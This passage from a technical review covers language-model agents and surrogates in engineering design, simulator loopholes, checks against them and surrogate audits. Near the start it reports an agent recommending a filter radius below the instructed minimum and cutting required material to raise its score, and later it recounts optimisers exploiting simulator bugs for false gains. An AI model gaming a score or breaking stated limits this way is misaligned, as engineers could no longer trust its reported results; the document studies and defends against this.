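The most effective settings were the amount of material and the penalty on intermediate densities. In one successful trial, the agent reduced the allowed material from 15 to 2 per cent of the available space. The solver found a stiff structure for that amount, but no rule ensured that 2 per cent was enough for a phone stand. The researchers printed several stands, but success in the trials was judged only by appearance. If a setting is also a requirement, the software should lock it before the agent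 starts.

Stewart and colleagues describe several failures that could occur with any solver:

| What happened | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The agent asked for a gradual increase in the density penalty, which the software did not offer, and the run went ahead without it | The agent judged a strategy that had never run |
| The instructions set a minimum of 1.5 for the filter radius, and the agent recommended 1.0 and then 0.5 | A limit written only in the instructions is not a limit |
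| The agent increased the filter radius to get thinner members, although a larger radius makes them thicker | The score rose because of other changes, so the wrong explanation survived for two more revisions |
| The agent requested six changes at once and the score fell from 4 to 1 | Nobody could tell which change did the damage |

Mashak and Schrum's software avoids the first two problems by rejecting unknown algorithms and out-of-range values and returning an error to the language model.

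In the trial with the six simultaneous changes, the agent halved the material's stiffness, Young's modulus $E$, to make the members thinner. This has no effect on the best shape. The quantity that the solver minimises is the compliance

$$c = F^{\top}K^{-1}F$$

where $F$ is the load and $K$ the stiffness matrix. Every entry of $K$ is proportional to $E$, so halving $E$ doubles the compliance of every possible structure and leaves their order unchanged. An agent that compared compliance before and after the change would conclude that the design had become worse, when only the number had changed.

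The scores were also unreliable. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Between the scoring model and four human reviewers, it was 0.14 for the phone stand and −0.06 for the beam, compared with 0.22 to 0.58 between pairs of human reviewers. The agent therefore revised the beam using scores that agreed with the reviewers no better than chance. Both language models were small open models. Larger ones might make fewer of these mistakes, but locking requirements and rejecting unknown settings would still be worthwhile.

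### Agents with a surrogate in the loop

Adding a surrogate lets an agent examine many more designs but makes it harder to tell where a gain came from. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Driven Framework for Industrial Design Automation*, describe a group of agents that write the specification, turn it into numbers, handle a surrogate and produce a digital prototype. They report that every module improved both computing time and the optimised result, and that the whole system beat a method based on document retrieval. The comparison uses pass@10, which counts a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds, so it is weak evidence of how the system would perform in a campaign with one attempt. Beating another language-model method also does not show that the design chosen using the surrogate would perform as predicted in a simulation.

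*Agentic Risk-Aware Set-Based Engineering Design* (2026) applies several agents to the early design of an airfoil, with a person in the loop. In set-based design, engineers keep a group of candidates and gradually narrow it instead of committing to one. The framework manages risk through the conditional value-at-risk, the average loss in the worst share of cases:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{q} = E\big[L \mid L \ge \ell_q\big]$$

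where $L$ is the loss and $\ell_q$ the level that it stays below with probability $q$. Suppose two airfoils have the same average lift-to-drag ratio of 100, but in the worst tenth of flight conditions one averages 95 and the other 70. With $q = 0.9$, this measure favours the first. It covers only the uncertainties that someone has included. If a surrogate supplies the ratios, its own error counts only if the calculation adds it.

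The electric-motor agents that Starostina and colleagues cite combine the parts more fully, since their finite-element runs can correct the surrogate's mistakes during the search. They beat a search that had the same budget but no surrogate, so the gain could come from the surrogate, the agents or both. Comparing the agents with a conventional optimiser that uses the same surrogate would separate the two effects, provided that the budget also includes the simulations used to train the surrogate.

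Equal budgets would not help in the *ShapeBench* car task, because users cannot re-simulate the winning shapes and an agent using the same surrogate would receive the same false scores. The agent could question the drooping rears only by looking at the geometry. *WingBench* is a better model for such a test because it gives optimisers and language-model agents a surrogate and the same number of CFD runs.

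In the particle-detector study, *Large Language Models for Physics Instrument Design*, the language model proposes layouts and a trust-region optimiser, rather than reinforcement learning, refines every valid one. Readers therefore cannot tell from the final score alone how much the model and the optimiser each contributed. Running the same optimiser from randomly chosen valid layouts, with the same number of evaluations, would measure what the language model's proposals add.

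## Finding and closing loopholes in simulators and scores

An optimiser can exploit loopholes in the solver even when it runs the solver on every design and uses no surrogate. Structural engineers encountered this problem in topology optimisation long before language models, and they found a lasting fix for one important case.

### Checkerboard patterns

Early topology-optimised structures often had checkerboard patterns of solid and empty elements. *Numerical instabilities in topology optimization* (Sigmund and Petersson, 1998) recounts that researchers once thought these patterns were an optimal microstructure. Two studies in the mid-1990s then showed that the simulation overstates their stiffness.

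The usual simulation uses square elements with a node at each corner. Two solid elements that meet diagonally share one node, and the simulation passes the full force through it. In a real part, this contact would have no width and would give way under load. These elements cannot represent that local deformation because their edges stay straight. If the whole pattern stretches evenly, the forces from the two solid elements at each node cancel, and the calculated stiffness is the average of solid and empty material.

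That average scores very well in the optimisation. In the common SIMP method, an element of density $\rho$, between 0 (empty) and 1 (solid), has stiffness $\rho^p E_0$, where $E_0$ is the stiffness of solid material and $p$ is usually 3. Raising the density to this power gives intermediate elements little stiffness for the material they use, so the result consists mostly of solid and empty elements. The table compares ways of using half the material in a flat sheet.

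| Layout with half the material | Stiffness relative to solid |
|---|---|
| Even density of 0.5, with $p=3$ | 0.125 |
| Checkerboard, as calculated with four-node elements | 0.5 |
| Theoretical maximum for a real material equally stiff in all directions | 0.25 |
| Real checkerboard with squares touching only at corners | Almost 0 |

The checkerboard's calculated stiffness is four times that of the even layout and twice the theoretical maximum. The checkerboard also avoids the penalty on intermediate densities because every element is either solid or empty.

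Filtering removes the pattern. At each step, the optimiser uses the sensitivity $\partial f/\partial\rho_k$, the change in the objective $f$ when element $k$ becomes denser. Sigmund's filter replaces it with a weighted average over all elements closer than a radius $r_{\min}$:

$$\widehat{\frac{\partial f}{\partial \rho_k}} = \frac{1}{\rho_k\sum_i H_i}\sum_i H_i\,\rho_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial \rho_i}, \qquad H_i = r_{\min}-\mathrm{dist}(k,i)$$

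An empty element between solid ones now takes on part of their sensitivity, so the optimiser adds material there and the alternating pattern disappears. The radius also sets a rough minimum width for the members. It should be a fixed length, because a radius defined as a number of elements shrinks as the mesh gets finer.

The filter began as a rule of thumb. Bourdin's *Filters in topology optimization* (2001) applied the averaging to the densities themselves and proved that the modified problem has solutions and that finite-element results converge. Bourdin's short account of this work, *Filters*, adds that the original filter uses exactly the sensitivities of the modified problem. *Numerical analysis of the SIMP model for the topology optimization problem* (2022) states that suitable methods of this kind prevent checkerboards from persisting as the mesh is refined.

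Other remedies are less complete. Elements with eight or nine nodes model the corners better but take more computing time, and in one example they prevented checkerboards only when $p$ was below 2.29. *Modular-topology optimization of structures and mechanisms with free material design and clustering* (2021) mentions keeping the original mesh for the design and calculating the response on a finer one. *An AI-Assisted Design Method for Topology Optimization Without Pre-Optimized Training Data* (2020) trained a neural generator with a penalty for checkerboards. The first version also penalized good designs without a visible pattern, so the researchers made it less sensitive to small values.

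Sigmund and Petersson warn against smoothing the finished picture, because this hides the checkerboard pattern but leaves the false stiffness in the result. Many commercial programs at the time smoothed their images automatically. The problem still needs attention. *STORX* (2026), an open-source MATLAB framework, includes a density filter and shows a bracket with and without checkerboards. According to *Settings of the Mesh Filter* in SIMULIA's Tosca manual, Tosca runs without a filter unless the user specifies a radius.

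### Exploits from evolutionary design

Checkerboards come from a known weakness of one type of element, but other exploits depend on errors that nobody had noticed. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of such exploits from researchers who used evolutionary algorithms.

In the 1990s, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of jointed blocks and rewarded them for swimming. Some reached impossible speeds by quickly twitching small body parts. The simulator used Euler's method, which assumes that velocity and force stay constant during each time step. A simple spring shows why this can create energy. If the spring oscillates with angular frequency $\omega$ and the time step is $\Delta t$, Euler's method multiplies its energy at every step by

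$$1+(\omega\,\Delta t)^2$$

Over 100 steps, the energy grows by 1 per cent for a slow movement with $\omega\Delta t = 0.01$ and more than 5,000-fold for a fast one with $\omega\Delta t = 0.3$. A test on ordinary movements would have shown almost no error, but the search favoured the movements with the largest error.

In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved a controller for the brakes that stop an aircraft landing on a carrier. He expected a long search, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They applied so much force that its value exceeded what the computer could store and rolled over to zero. The program then recorded no stress on the aircraft or pilot and gave a perfect score.

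### The solar-panel study

Brenner and colleagues, from Google and Harvard, report the same problem in their solar study, which used a search guided by a language model. The study started from a 2012 paper in which Bernardi and colleagues showed that three-dimensional arrangements of panels can collect more energy than a flat panel on the same area of roof. A coding agent found the original program and reproduced the results, and the team corrected several small errors in the program's optics.

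The language model wrote programs that each output a list of triangular panels. For each list, the simulator calculated the sun's position every six minutes on 21 June in Boston. It divided the panels into small cells, traced a ray from each cell's centre towards the sun to check for shadows, and added up the energy over the day.

The search soon found structures with floating panels that had about four times the flat panel's yield, as sunlight could pass underneath them and reach other panels. The coding agent identified the fault and proposed a connectivity check. The check starts from the panels that touch the ground and repeatedly adds any panel that shares a corner point with one already reached. If any panel remains unreached, the structure receives a heavy penalty.

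This check rules out floating panels, but a structure that passes may still be unable to stand. A panel that hangs from one corner passes, although its connection is as weak as the single-point contacts in a checkerboard pattern. A panel that rests on the middle of another can fail the check because the two share no corner point. Requiring panels to share edges and calculating the stress under wind would better match what a roof needs.

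With the connectivity check in place, the search began producing the slivers and stacked panels described earlier, which the ray tracer did not register as solid. Brenner and colleagues added a penalty for overlapping panels. They also had to enforce the limits of the permitted space, since some structures had extended beyond it, which kept them out of shadows.

In each round, the search proposed structures, the simulator scored them, and the coding agent and a human expert looked for designs that broke the laws of physics. The agent then changed the simulator or the scoring rule, and the team started a new search. The table gives the results after the patches. The second column compares the total panel area with the area of roof covered.

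| Structure | Panel area | Yield relative to flat panel |
|---|---|---|
| Flat panel | 1 | 1.00 |
| Sawtooth roof with two walls | Up to 3 | 1.82 |
| Table-like roof with two walls | Up to 3 | 1.99 |
| Open cube from 2012 | 5 | 2.24 |
| Cavity open to the south, with a central divider | Up to 5 | 2.30 |
| Tilted grid, like a waffle | Up to 20 | 2.29 |

The best structure yields 2.9 per cent more than the open cube with the same panel area. The table-like structure may be more useful, because it reaches 89 per cent of the cube's yield with 40 per cent less panel area. A flat panel produces the most energy per square metre of panel, so these structures make sense only where roof space is scarce.

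A simple energy limit would have exposed the fourfold score. The direct sunlight entering a cube with side $L$ at any moment is

$$P_{\text{in}} = I L^2\big[\cos\theta_z + \sin\theta_z\,(|\sin\phi_s|+|\cos\phi_s|)\big]$$

where $I$ is the intensity of the sunlight, $\theta_z$ the sun's angle from the vertical and $\phi_s$ its compass direction. With the study's formula for $I$, this adds up over the day to about 2.2 times the sunlight on the base. A flat panel reflects some of its light, so a structure that absorbed every ray would yield about 2.6 times as much as the panel. Floating panels alone therefore cannot explain a factor of four. Either the simulator was already counting some light twice, or panels were sticking out of the permitted space.

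The same limit helps explain why the waffle gained nothing from its extra panels, since the best structures already collect about 90 per cent of the light that enters the cube. Brenner and colleagues attribute the lack of gain to the panels shading each other, which is consistent with the limit.

A gain of 2.9 per cent is small compared with what the simulator leaves out. It models a single clear summer day, so the waffle's 19-degree tilt matches the noon sun on the solstice and may be wrong for the rest of the year. It includes only direct sunlight and one reflection, and ignores losses in the wiring, although cells connected in series lose power when some are in shade. The paper gives no estimate of the numerical error, so a smaller cell size or time step might change the order of the top two structures.

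### Tests for simulator exploitation

The tests below cover different kinds of error, and no single one would have caught all the exploits described so far.

| Test | What it reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| List the physics that the solver omits | Floating panels, where gravity is missing | Numerical errors and omissions nobody thought of |
| Refine the mesh or time step | Checkerboards, twitching swimmers | Missing physics, number overflow |
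| Run a second solver | Bugs in one program, such as the brake overflow | Simplifications that both solvers share |
| Change the design slightly | Slivers and gaps that work only at exact sizes | Floating panels and other exploits that survive small changes |
| Test against conservation laws | Energy from nowhere, light counted twice | Any false gain below the limit |
| Reject degenerate geometry | Slivers, overlaps, loose parts | Faults in designs with an ordinary shape |
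| Inspect sudden jumps in score | The brake overflow, the fourfold solar yield | Exploits that grow gradually |

The engineer should first list the physics that the simulator omits, so that the problem can be changed before any search begins. For each omission, the engineer asks what kind of design would benefit from it. For example, a solver that omits buckling favours thin struts in compression, and one that omits contact allows parts to pass through each other. The engineer can then add the missing effect, set a limit that excludes such designs, or plan a separate check.

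When refining the mesh, it is important to re-simulate the same design instead of optimising again. A new optimisation on a finer mesh may legitimately find a different structure. In Sigmund and Petersson's example of a beam, the result on 5,400 elements was much more detailed than the result on 600. The baseline also needs the finer mesh, since its score may change too. If $x$ is the new design, $x_0$ the baseline and $f$ the score, the share of the gain that survives is

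$$\frac{f_{\text{fine}}(x)-f_{\text{fine}}(x_0)}{f_{\text{coarse}}(x)-f_{\text{coarse}}(x_0)}$$

Suppose a bracket is 20 per cent stiffer than the baseline on the original mesh and 12 per cent stiffer on a finer one. The surviving share of the gain is 0.6, and the engineer should refine the mesh again because the gain may shrink further.

Refinement has to include every numerical setting that could matter. Tracing more rays may not help if the gap between two panels is smaller than the tolerance of the shadow check. Lehman and colleagues also describe an experiment with evolved soft robots in which the simulator used a longer time step for robots with fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells, sank into the ground between steps, and were driven forward by the force the simulator applied to push them out. Running all the robots with the same short time step would have exposed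 this.

A related weakness arises when a program checks a rule only at fixed points. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which used the AlphaEvolve system to search for mathematical constructions, reports solutions that exploited such checks. For instance, a function that has to be positive everywhere can be positive at every tested point and negative in between. Similarly, a part could meet a stress limit at every checked point but exceed it elsewhere. Testing the final design at new, randomly chosen points is a simple precaution.

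A second solver is most useful if it uses a different method. Two programs that both use four-node elements will both overestimate the stiffness of a checkerboard. A more complete model can also reveal the effect of missing physics, as in the stent study, where a little over half the improvement remained. Starostina and colleagues reviewed earlier studies of design by language models and found no such independent check.

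When engineers test a design by changing it slightly, the changes should be about as large as the manufacturing tolerance. If a change of a tenth of a millimetre removes the gain, they can reject the design without knowing whether the simulator was wrong, because a workshop could not make it reliably. Rotating the mesh or shifting it by half an element while keeping the design fixed also helps, because a checkerboard pattern depends on lining up with the elements.

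Conservation laws can provide an upper limit, as with the light entering the cube or *NeutronGym*'s limit on beam intensity. The engineer can also check that the support forces equal the loads in a structural simulation, or that as much mass leaves a flow simulation as enters it. These checks confirm that the solver solved its equations, but not that the equations describe the real part. The checkerboard, for example, passes a force balance, and only comparing its stiffness with the theoretical maximum reveals the problem.

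Geometry checks need upper as well as lower limits. One evolved lens system in Lehman and colleagues' collection performed twice as well as earlier designs and met every written requirement, but it contained a lens more than 20 metres thick, which a maximum thickness would have excluded.

When a design's score jumps, a person should look at the geometry and identify the cause before rejecting the design, because it may be sound. In another experiment, researchers searched for the fastest way for a six-legged robot to walk at every level of foot contact, and assumed that walking with no foot contact was impossible. The search found a gait in which the robot turned onto its back and walked on its elbows. Deleting every surprising result would have removed this valid solution.

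The checks can be ordered by computing time. Geometry checks and energy limits are fast enough to apply to every design in the search. Finer meshes and small changes suit the best few designs of each round, and a slow second solver may be practical for only one or two.

### Whether patching comes to an end

A patch fixes an exploit that someone has already found, but the next search may find another. Past experience supports both pessimism and some confidence.

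Closing one loophole can leave others open. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment in which two teams of simulated agents learned to play hide-and-seek. The hiders first escaped by running forever across an unlimited plain, so the researchers added walls and a penalty for leaving the area. Later, the seekers learned to ride on boxes because the simulator let them propel themselves without touching the ground, and the hiders learned to force ramps out through the walls. In Lehman and colleagues' collection, a search for low-energy arrangements of carbon placed all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected their energy model, but the next search found another impossible arrangement, and they ended the collaboration.

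Other cases ended well. After Sims repaired his simulator, the creatures evolved many ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics. The solar study reported no further exploits after its patches, which is encouraging but weak evidence because the paper presents only three searches with the patched simulator. Even if the inspectors would have noticed any exploit in those three, the chance that the next search finds one could be as high as 63 per cent, by the confidence formula used earlier for the aerospace agent's ten successes.

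The kind of patch probably matters more than the number of rounds. A penalty for overlapping panels covers one way of exploiting errors in the ray tracer. On a fine enough mesh, a filter with a fixed radius prevents the density from alternating between neighbouring elements, so it excludes every checkerboard, including those no search has yet produced. An engineer can likewise set a minimum thickness and gap that the solver resolves well, or replace an unstable time-stepping method instead of limiting how fast a part can move.

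This supports the view that a finite set of checks can be enough for a given class of parts. For metal brackets of one general shape, with known loads and a solver that engineers have used for years, the list of likely failures is short. Checks for a connected shape, a minimum member width, a converged mesh, balanced forces, and limits on stress and buckling would cover most of them. The argument is weaker when the search can produce any geometry, as in the solar study, or when the solver is new. It also applies better to numerical errors than to missing physics, because refining a mesh can reveal an unexpected error but cannot add an effect that the equations leave out.

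The set of checks has to be tested again when the class of parts changes. With a stronger optimiser, a new load or a less restricted description of the shape, a search can reach designs that earlier searches did not. It is therefore worth keeping every rejected design and rerunning all of them after each change to the simulator, to check that old exploits stay closed. The collection should also include a few good designs, because a new patch may wrongly reject them. The baseline and earlier winners need new scores after every patch, since results from two versions of a simulator are not comparable.

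## Verifying the chosen design

At the end of a campaign, an engineer uses the chosen design's reported gain to decide whether to build it. To keep that figure reliable, engineers can use predictions to choose what to try next, but they must base every reported result on a reference evaluation.

### Separating proposals from results

Ma and Zhao prove that this rule is enough to stop a bad surrogate from producing a false result. They divide a search into proposing steps (training surrogates, generating candidates and choosing which ones to simulate) and certifying steps (ruling out a design, stopping the search and reporting a value). If every certifying step uses only reference evaluations and correct confidence intervals, the conclusions hold at the stated confidence however wrong the surrogate is, although a bad surrogate still wastes simulations.

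Ma and Zhao tried this on their gradient-boosting task, with searches that always recommended the best setting evaluated so far. A search guided by a sound surrogate reached the target quality after 94 evaluations, compared with 204 for random choices. A surrogate fitted only to the worse half of the settings did worse than random choices for most of the 340 evaluations, but the true result of each recommended setting was still known. Ma and Zhao then accepted the setting which that surrogate predicted to be best, without evaluating it. The predicted score was 0.43, and the true score was 0.34.

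### How predictions confirm themselves

Some programs enlarge a small data set by adding a surrogate's predictions to its training data. This is acceptable for choosing what to try next, but dangerous when the program also counts the predictions as measurements in deciding which design is best.

Ma and Zhao construct a case with only two designs. Say that design A is worth 0 and design B is worth 100, but the surrogate predicts 100 for A and 0 for B. In each round, the program records one prediction for each design as if it were a measurement. After $k$ rounds, the average is 100 for A and 0 for B. The confidence intervals narrow as the records accumulate. If their half-width is $100/\sqrt{k}$, the lower end of A's interval lies above the upper end of B's once

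$$100-\frac{100}{\sqrt{k}} > 0+\frac{100}{\sqrt{k}}$$

This is true from the fifth round on, so the program always certifies the worthless design after five rounds, without running any simulations. The formula for the interval assumes that each record adds information, but five copies of one prediction contain no more information than one copy. Ma and Zhao prove the same result for programs that choose between control policies and mix episodes from a learned simulator with real ones.

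If a database stores the source of every number, the program can easily enforce the rule by calculating intervals and reported values from reference evaluations alone. A prediction can still count as evidence in a final result if its error has been measured against reference evaluations of designs selected with the surrogate in the same way.

### Auditing the surrogate's choices

If a campaign ends with one design, the engineer should simply simulate that design. An audit is useful when a surrogate will make many choices that nobody can check individually, for example when a company uses it to size a new bracket for every order. Ma and Zhao's audit checks only champions, the designs that the surrogate ranks first:

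1. Fix the surrogate, the source of candidates, the pool size and the largest acceptable over-prediction.
2. Draw a new pool, for example 100 candidates.
3. Let the surrogate choose its champion.
4. Run the reference evaluation on the champion only.
5. Count a failure if the prediction exceeds the true value by more than the acceptable amount.
6. Repeat with a new pool each time.

About 300 rounds without a failure support a failure rate below 1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, by the formula used earlier for the aerospace agent. Allowing one failure raises the requirement to 473 rounds, and the engineer has to choose that number before the audit starts. Extending an audit each time it fails gives extra chances to pass and lowers the real confidence.

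Checking random designs takes far more evaluations. If the surrogate over-predicts a share $p$ of all candidates, the chance that a pool of $N$ contains at least one of them is

$$1-(1-p)^N \le Np$$

In the worst case, the surrogate picks such a design whenever the pool contains one. To guarantee a failure rate below 1 per cent for pools of 100, the engineer must show that $p$ is below 0.01 per cent, which takes about 30,000 clean checks. Random checks can also lead the engineer to reject a safe surrogate, such as the random forests described earlier.

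If the champions pass this audit, they perform roughly as predicted, but the pool may still have contained a much better design. Ma and Zhao describe a second audit for that risk, which compares each champion with a fresh candidate. For pools of 100, it needs about 6,000 evaluations to support even a 10 per cent failure rate, and they prove that no other kind of audit can do fundamentally better.

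A third, less demanding option is to set a lower bound on the champions' true performance. The engineer evaluates 120 champions and uses the twelfth-lowest result as the bound. With 95 per cent confidence, at most 20 per cent of later champions will fall below it. Across 16 test configurations, between 4 and 15 per cent did. When the bound was based on 120 random designs instead, up to 99 per cent of champions fell below it.

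Whether 300 rounds are practical depends on the simulation's speed. They would take a little over three minutes for the power converter and 25 days for the stent. Each round also has to use the surrogate the way the company will. If a genetic algorithm produces the designs, each round has to be a complete search from a new random start.

### When an audit expires

An audit applies only to one fitted surrogate, one source of candidates and one reference evaluation. Retraining the surrogate invalidates the audit, even if the method and the amount of data stay the same, because two fits of the same kind can behave in opposite ways. A new load case, a wider range for a design variable or a different generator also invalidates it. The surrogate's own predictions cannot replace a new audit, for the same reason that they cannot certify a design.

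Ma and Zhao measured how quickly an old audit becomes unreliable when the candidates change. They audited surrogates on the neural-network architectures, using the 120-evaluation floor, and then drew some of the candidates from the weakest third of the architectures. When 30 per cent of candidates came from that third, up to 22 per cent of champions fell below the old floor, just over the permitted 20 per cent. When 60 per cent did, up to 27 per cent of champions fell below it. All 48 audits that they repeated on the new candidates held.

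They also changed the objective from accuracy on one set of images to accuracy on two others. The surrogates' rank correlation with the true results stayed between about 0.6 and 0.7, so this common accuracy check did not reveal the change. The old floors no longer applied because they were for the first set of images, but new audits of 120 evaluations produced valid floors in all 24 cases.

### What audited surrogates save

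Ma and Zhao also counted the reference evaluations needed to find architectures in the top 1 per cent. Random search needs 100 evaluations per success on average. With a surrogate choosing from pools of 100, about one champion in four was in the top 1 per cent, so each success took about four evaluations. The surrogate's 200 training evaluations and the audit's 120 come on top. For a campaign that finds $T$ such designs, the number of evaluations per design is

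$$\frac{1}{0.253}+\frac{320}{T}$$

| Designs found | Evaluations per design | Saving over random search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 324 | None |
| 4 | 84 | 1.2 times |
| 25 | 17 | 6 times |
| 100 | 7.2 | 14 times |
| 1,000 | 4.3 | 23 times |
| Training and audit not counted | 4.0 | 25 times |

The abstract's figure of 25 times leaves out the evaluations used for training and the audit, or spreads them over an unlimited number of designs. To find one good design, the surrogate would have taken more than three times as many evaluations as random search. The table also assumes the minimum audit of 120 evaluations. With the stricter audit of 300 rounds, the saving for 100 designs would fall from 14 times to about 11 times.

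Random search is a weak baseline. Ma and Zhao acknowledge that Bayesian optimisation, which most engineers would use instead, could narrow the gap. The tasks also involve no physical parts or failed simulations, so the savings may be quite different for brackets or wings.

The savings also apply only to finding a good design. Proving that a design is the best, or nearly the best, on a fixed list takes far more evaluations. Ma and Zhao needed an average of 480,555 noisy evaluations to certify that one of the 1,152 gradient-boosting settings was within 5 per cent of the best. An engineer should therefore report the design's performance without calling it optimal.

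Even a perfect audit depends on the reference evaluation being correct. Ma and Zhao describe an autonomous laboratory that was guided by a machine-learning search of millions of crystals and reported dozens of new compounds. Other researchers re-examined the same evidence and concluded that most of the compounds were misidentified or already known. The laboratory had made and measured real samples, but the measurements were misinterpreted. Finding that kind of error requires a different and better source of evidence.

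### Checking at higher fidelity and under variation

The next source is usually a more complete simulation that the search has never used. As with a finer mesh, the engineer should run it on both the new design and the baseline. In the stent study, this kind of check reduced the estimated improvement from 25 to 14 per cent.

Once an engineer uses the more complete model to choose the winner, its score for that design is no longer an independent check. If the engineer runs it on ten designs and reports the best score, random mesh error makes that score too favourable on average, the same selection effect that occurs with a surrogate. Simulating the winner again on a new mesh and reporting the second result removes this bias.

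Manufacturing variation can reverse a ranking that both simulations confirm. Let $d$ be the deviation of one dimension from its drawing, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and compare two designs:

| Design | Performance | On the drawing | Average of parts made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow peak | $103-40d^2$ | 103 | 93 |
| Broad peak | $100-4d^2$ | 100 | 99 |

An optimiser would choose a narrow performance peak over a slightly lower, broad one, but manufactured parts vary and would perform better with the broad one. To check for this, an engineer can simulate the design with random deviations in its dimensions, material properties and loads. If 59 such variants all meet a limit, the engineer can be 95 per cent confident that at least 95 per cent of parts will meet it, provided that the assumed variation is realistic. To claim an improvement over a baseline design, the engineer needs to test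 the baseline in the same way.

### Designs that researchers built and measured

Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Automatic Design of Efficient Underwater Gliders*, used a surrogate model to design a glider and tested it in a swimming pool. A glider has no propeller. It takes in or expels water to sink or rise, and its wings turn this into forward motion. The researchers trained a neural network on CFD results to predict lift and drag, and used an evolutionary optimiser to find the hull shape with the highest lift-to-drag ratio. They limited the search to blends of 20 base shapes to keep it where the network had data.

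A scale model of the design for a 9-degree angle of attack was 3D-printed and measured in a wind tunnel at matching Reynolds numbers.

| Angle of attack | Predicted ratio | Wind-tunnel ratio | Error relative to measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.97 | 1.10 | +79% |
| 4° | 5.77 | 5.35 | +8% |
| 6° | 7.05 | 7.24 | −3% |
| 9° | 7.53 | 7.28 | +3% |

The agreement is good at the angle for which the optimiser designed the shape. The paper gives the average error as 4.5 per cent, which MIT EECS's news article *AI shapes autonomous underwater "gliders"* rounds to about 5 per cent. The 4.5 per cent figure appears to be the average error of 0.34 divided by the largest predicted ratio. This calculation lets the negative error at 6 degrees cancel part of the other errors and hides the large relative error at zero degrees.

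In the pool, the complete 1.1-metre glider moved forward at 9.6 centimetres per second and sank at 3.8. In a steady glide, the ratio of these speeds equals the lift-to-drag ratio, so the glider achieved 2.5. The ratio in the simulation was about 7. Chen and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to friction on the surface details of the printed shells. This is plausible, since the simulated hull was smooth, but they did not measure the friction separately. Testing a sanded or coated shell would show how much the surface details contribute.

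The pool result is still far better than the ratio of 0.3 that Chen and colleagues quote for an earlier torpedo-shaped glider. But that glider was built by another group, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the new hull. Chen and colleagues' glider has interchangeable shells, so they could easily run a fairer test by fitting a plain torpedo-shaped shell to the same hardware and testing it in the same pool.

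*Accelerating shape optimization by deep neural networks with on-the-fly determined architecture* (2025) includes better controls. The researchers optimised ejectors, which are pumps without moving parts in which a jet of fluid draws in more fluid. They 3D-printed six shapes: two from a search that used CFD alone, two from a search with neural-network surrogates, the default design, and one with optimised lengths but the original wall shape. The last two make it possible to separate the effect of the new walls from that of the new lengths. The researchers measured each shape at several flow rates and built a CFD model of every measured point, so that simulation and experiment covered the same conditions. The experiment showed the trends that the optimisation had predicted. Agreement on trends may be enough to choose between designs, but promising a particular efficiency would also require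 agreement on the values.

*Predictive Prototyping* (2026) tests suggestions from a language model that could look up reference material. The researchers applied the suggestions to a hair-dryer attachment, built it and measured its airflow and noise. Airflow improved by 10 per cent, as predicted, but noise improved by 3 per cent, less than predicted. Elsewhere, the paper gives the gains as 5 and 2 per cent, perhaps because it uses a different baseline. Percentages of a decibel level are misleading. A separate generative design lowered the average level from 77.3 to 74.7 decibels, which is a 3 per cent reduction in decibels but a 45 per cent reduction in sound power. Its peak airflow was lower than the language model version's, at 10.2 rather than 12.4 metres per second, so neither design was better in both respects.

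Physical tests need repetition as much as simulations do. If identical parts vary with a standard deviation of 3 per cent and a team tests three of the old design and three of the new, the measured difference has a standard error of 2.4 per cent. A real gain of 5 per cent would be barely distinguishable from the variation between parts, and testing only one part of each design could easily rank the two designs in the wrong order.

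### What engineering standards require

Engineers had procedures for judging simulations long before they used machine learning. The best known come from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), whose solid-mechanics committee approved its first guide in 2006. In these procedures, verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly and that the mesh and time step are fine enough. Validation compares the solution with an experiment to test whether the equations describe the real part.

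ASME's *VVUQ Standards Portfolio* (2026) lists the current documents. VVUQ 10 covers solid mechanics, and VVUQ 20 covers fluid flow and heat transfer. VVUQ 20.1 describes how to combine comparisons at several points into one overall assessment. VVUQ 40 covers medical devices, and VVUQ 50.1 covers a model's life cycle from its first requirements to its retirement.

In the approach of VVUQ 20, the engineer compares a simulated value $S$ with a measured value $D$ and combines the uncertainties of both:

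$$E = S-D,\qquad u_{\text{val}}=\sqrt{u_{\text{num}}^2+u_{\text{input}}^2+u_D^2}$$

Here $u_{\text{num}}$ is the numerical uncertainty of the solution, $u_{\text{input}}$ is the effect of uncertain inputs such as material properties, and $u_D$ is the measurement uncertainty. If $E$ is much larger than $u_{\text{val}}$, the model is probably wrong. If $E$ is smaller than $u_{\text{val}}$, the experiment cannot separate the model's error from the other uncertainties.

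For the glider at 9 degrees, $E$ was 0.25. Chen and colleagues do not list the uncertainties, but if they were 0.1 for the numerics, 0.1 for the inputs and 0.2 for the wind tunnel, $u_{\text{val}}$ would be 0.24 and the test would not clearly show a model error. In the pool, $E$ was about 4.5, which no reasonable uncertainty could explain.

This comparison is valid for a stated quantity at a stated validation point, but an optimiser moves the design away from the points where the model was tested. A simulation that matched experiments on the old bracket may be wrong about a new one with thin, curved ribs. The engineer therefore needs at least one validation point close to the optimised design.

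The standards leave much to judgement. ASME's *Verification and Validation in Computations*, an overview of the earlier editions, explains that the field was not ready for step-by-step codes. The 2019 edition of the solid-mechanics standard, which ASME reaffirmed in 2025, still describes its purpose as providing a common language, a framework and "general guidance". Its committee wrote it for predictions with serious consequences and accepts less effort where budgets and risks are lower.

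Under VVUQ 40, the credibility required of a model rises with how heavily a decision relies on it and with the harm that a wrong decision would cause. If a stent simulation is used only to choose which three prototypes go to a fatigue test, an error wastes a prototype. If the simulation replaces the fatigue test, an error could injure a patient, so the model needs much stronger support. By the same reasoning, a surrogate needs little evidence if it only proposes designs, but a great deal if it replaces the final simulation.

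### Reporting a design gain

Readers can judge a reported gain only if the report identifies the model behind each number. *AI-Driven Performance-to-Design Generation and Optimization of Marine Propellers* (2026) does this well in one table. It first scores its generated propellers with its own neural network, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), and takes only selected designs to a second stage. The table of first-stage errors is labelled "MLP validation", so readers can see that the errors are a surrogate's estimates.

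The table below lists what a credible report should state, with entries for an invented bracket.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
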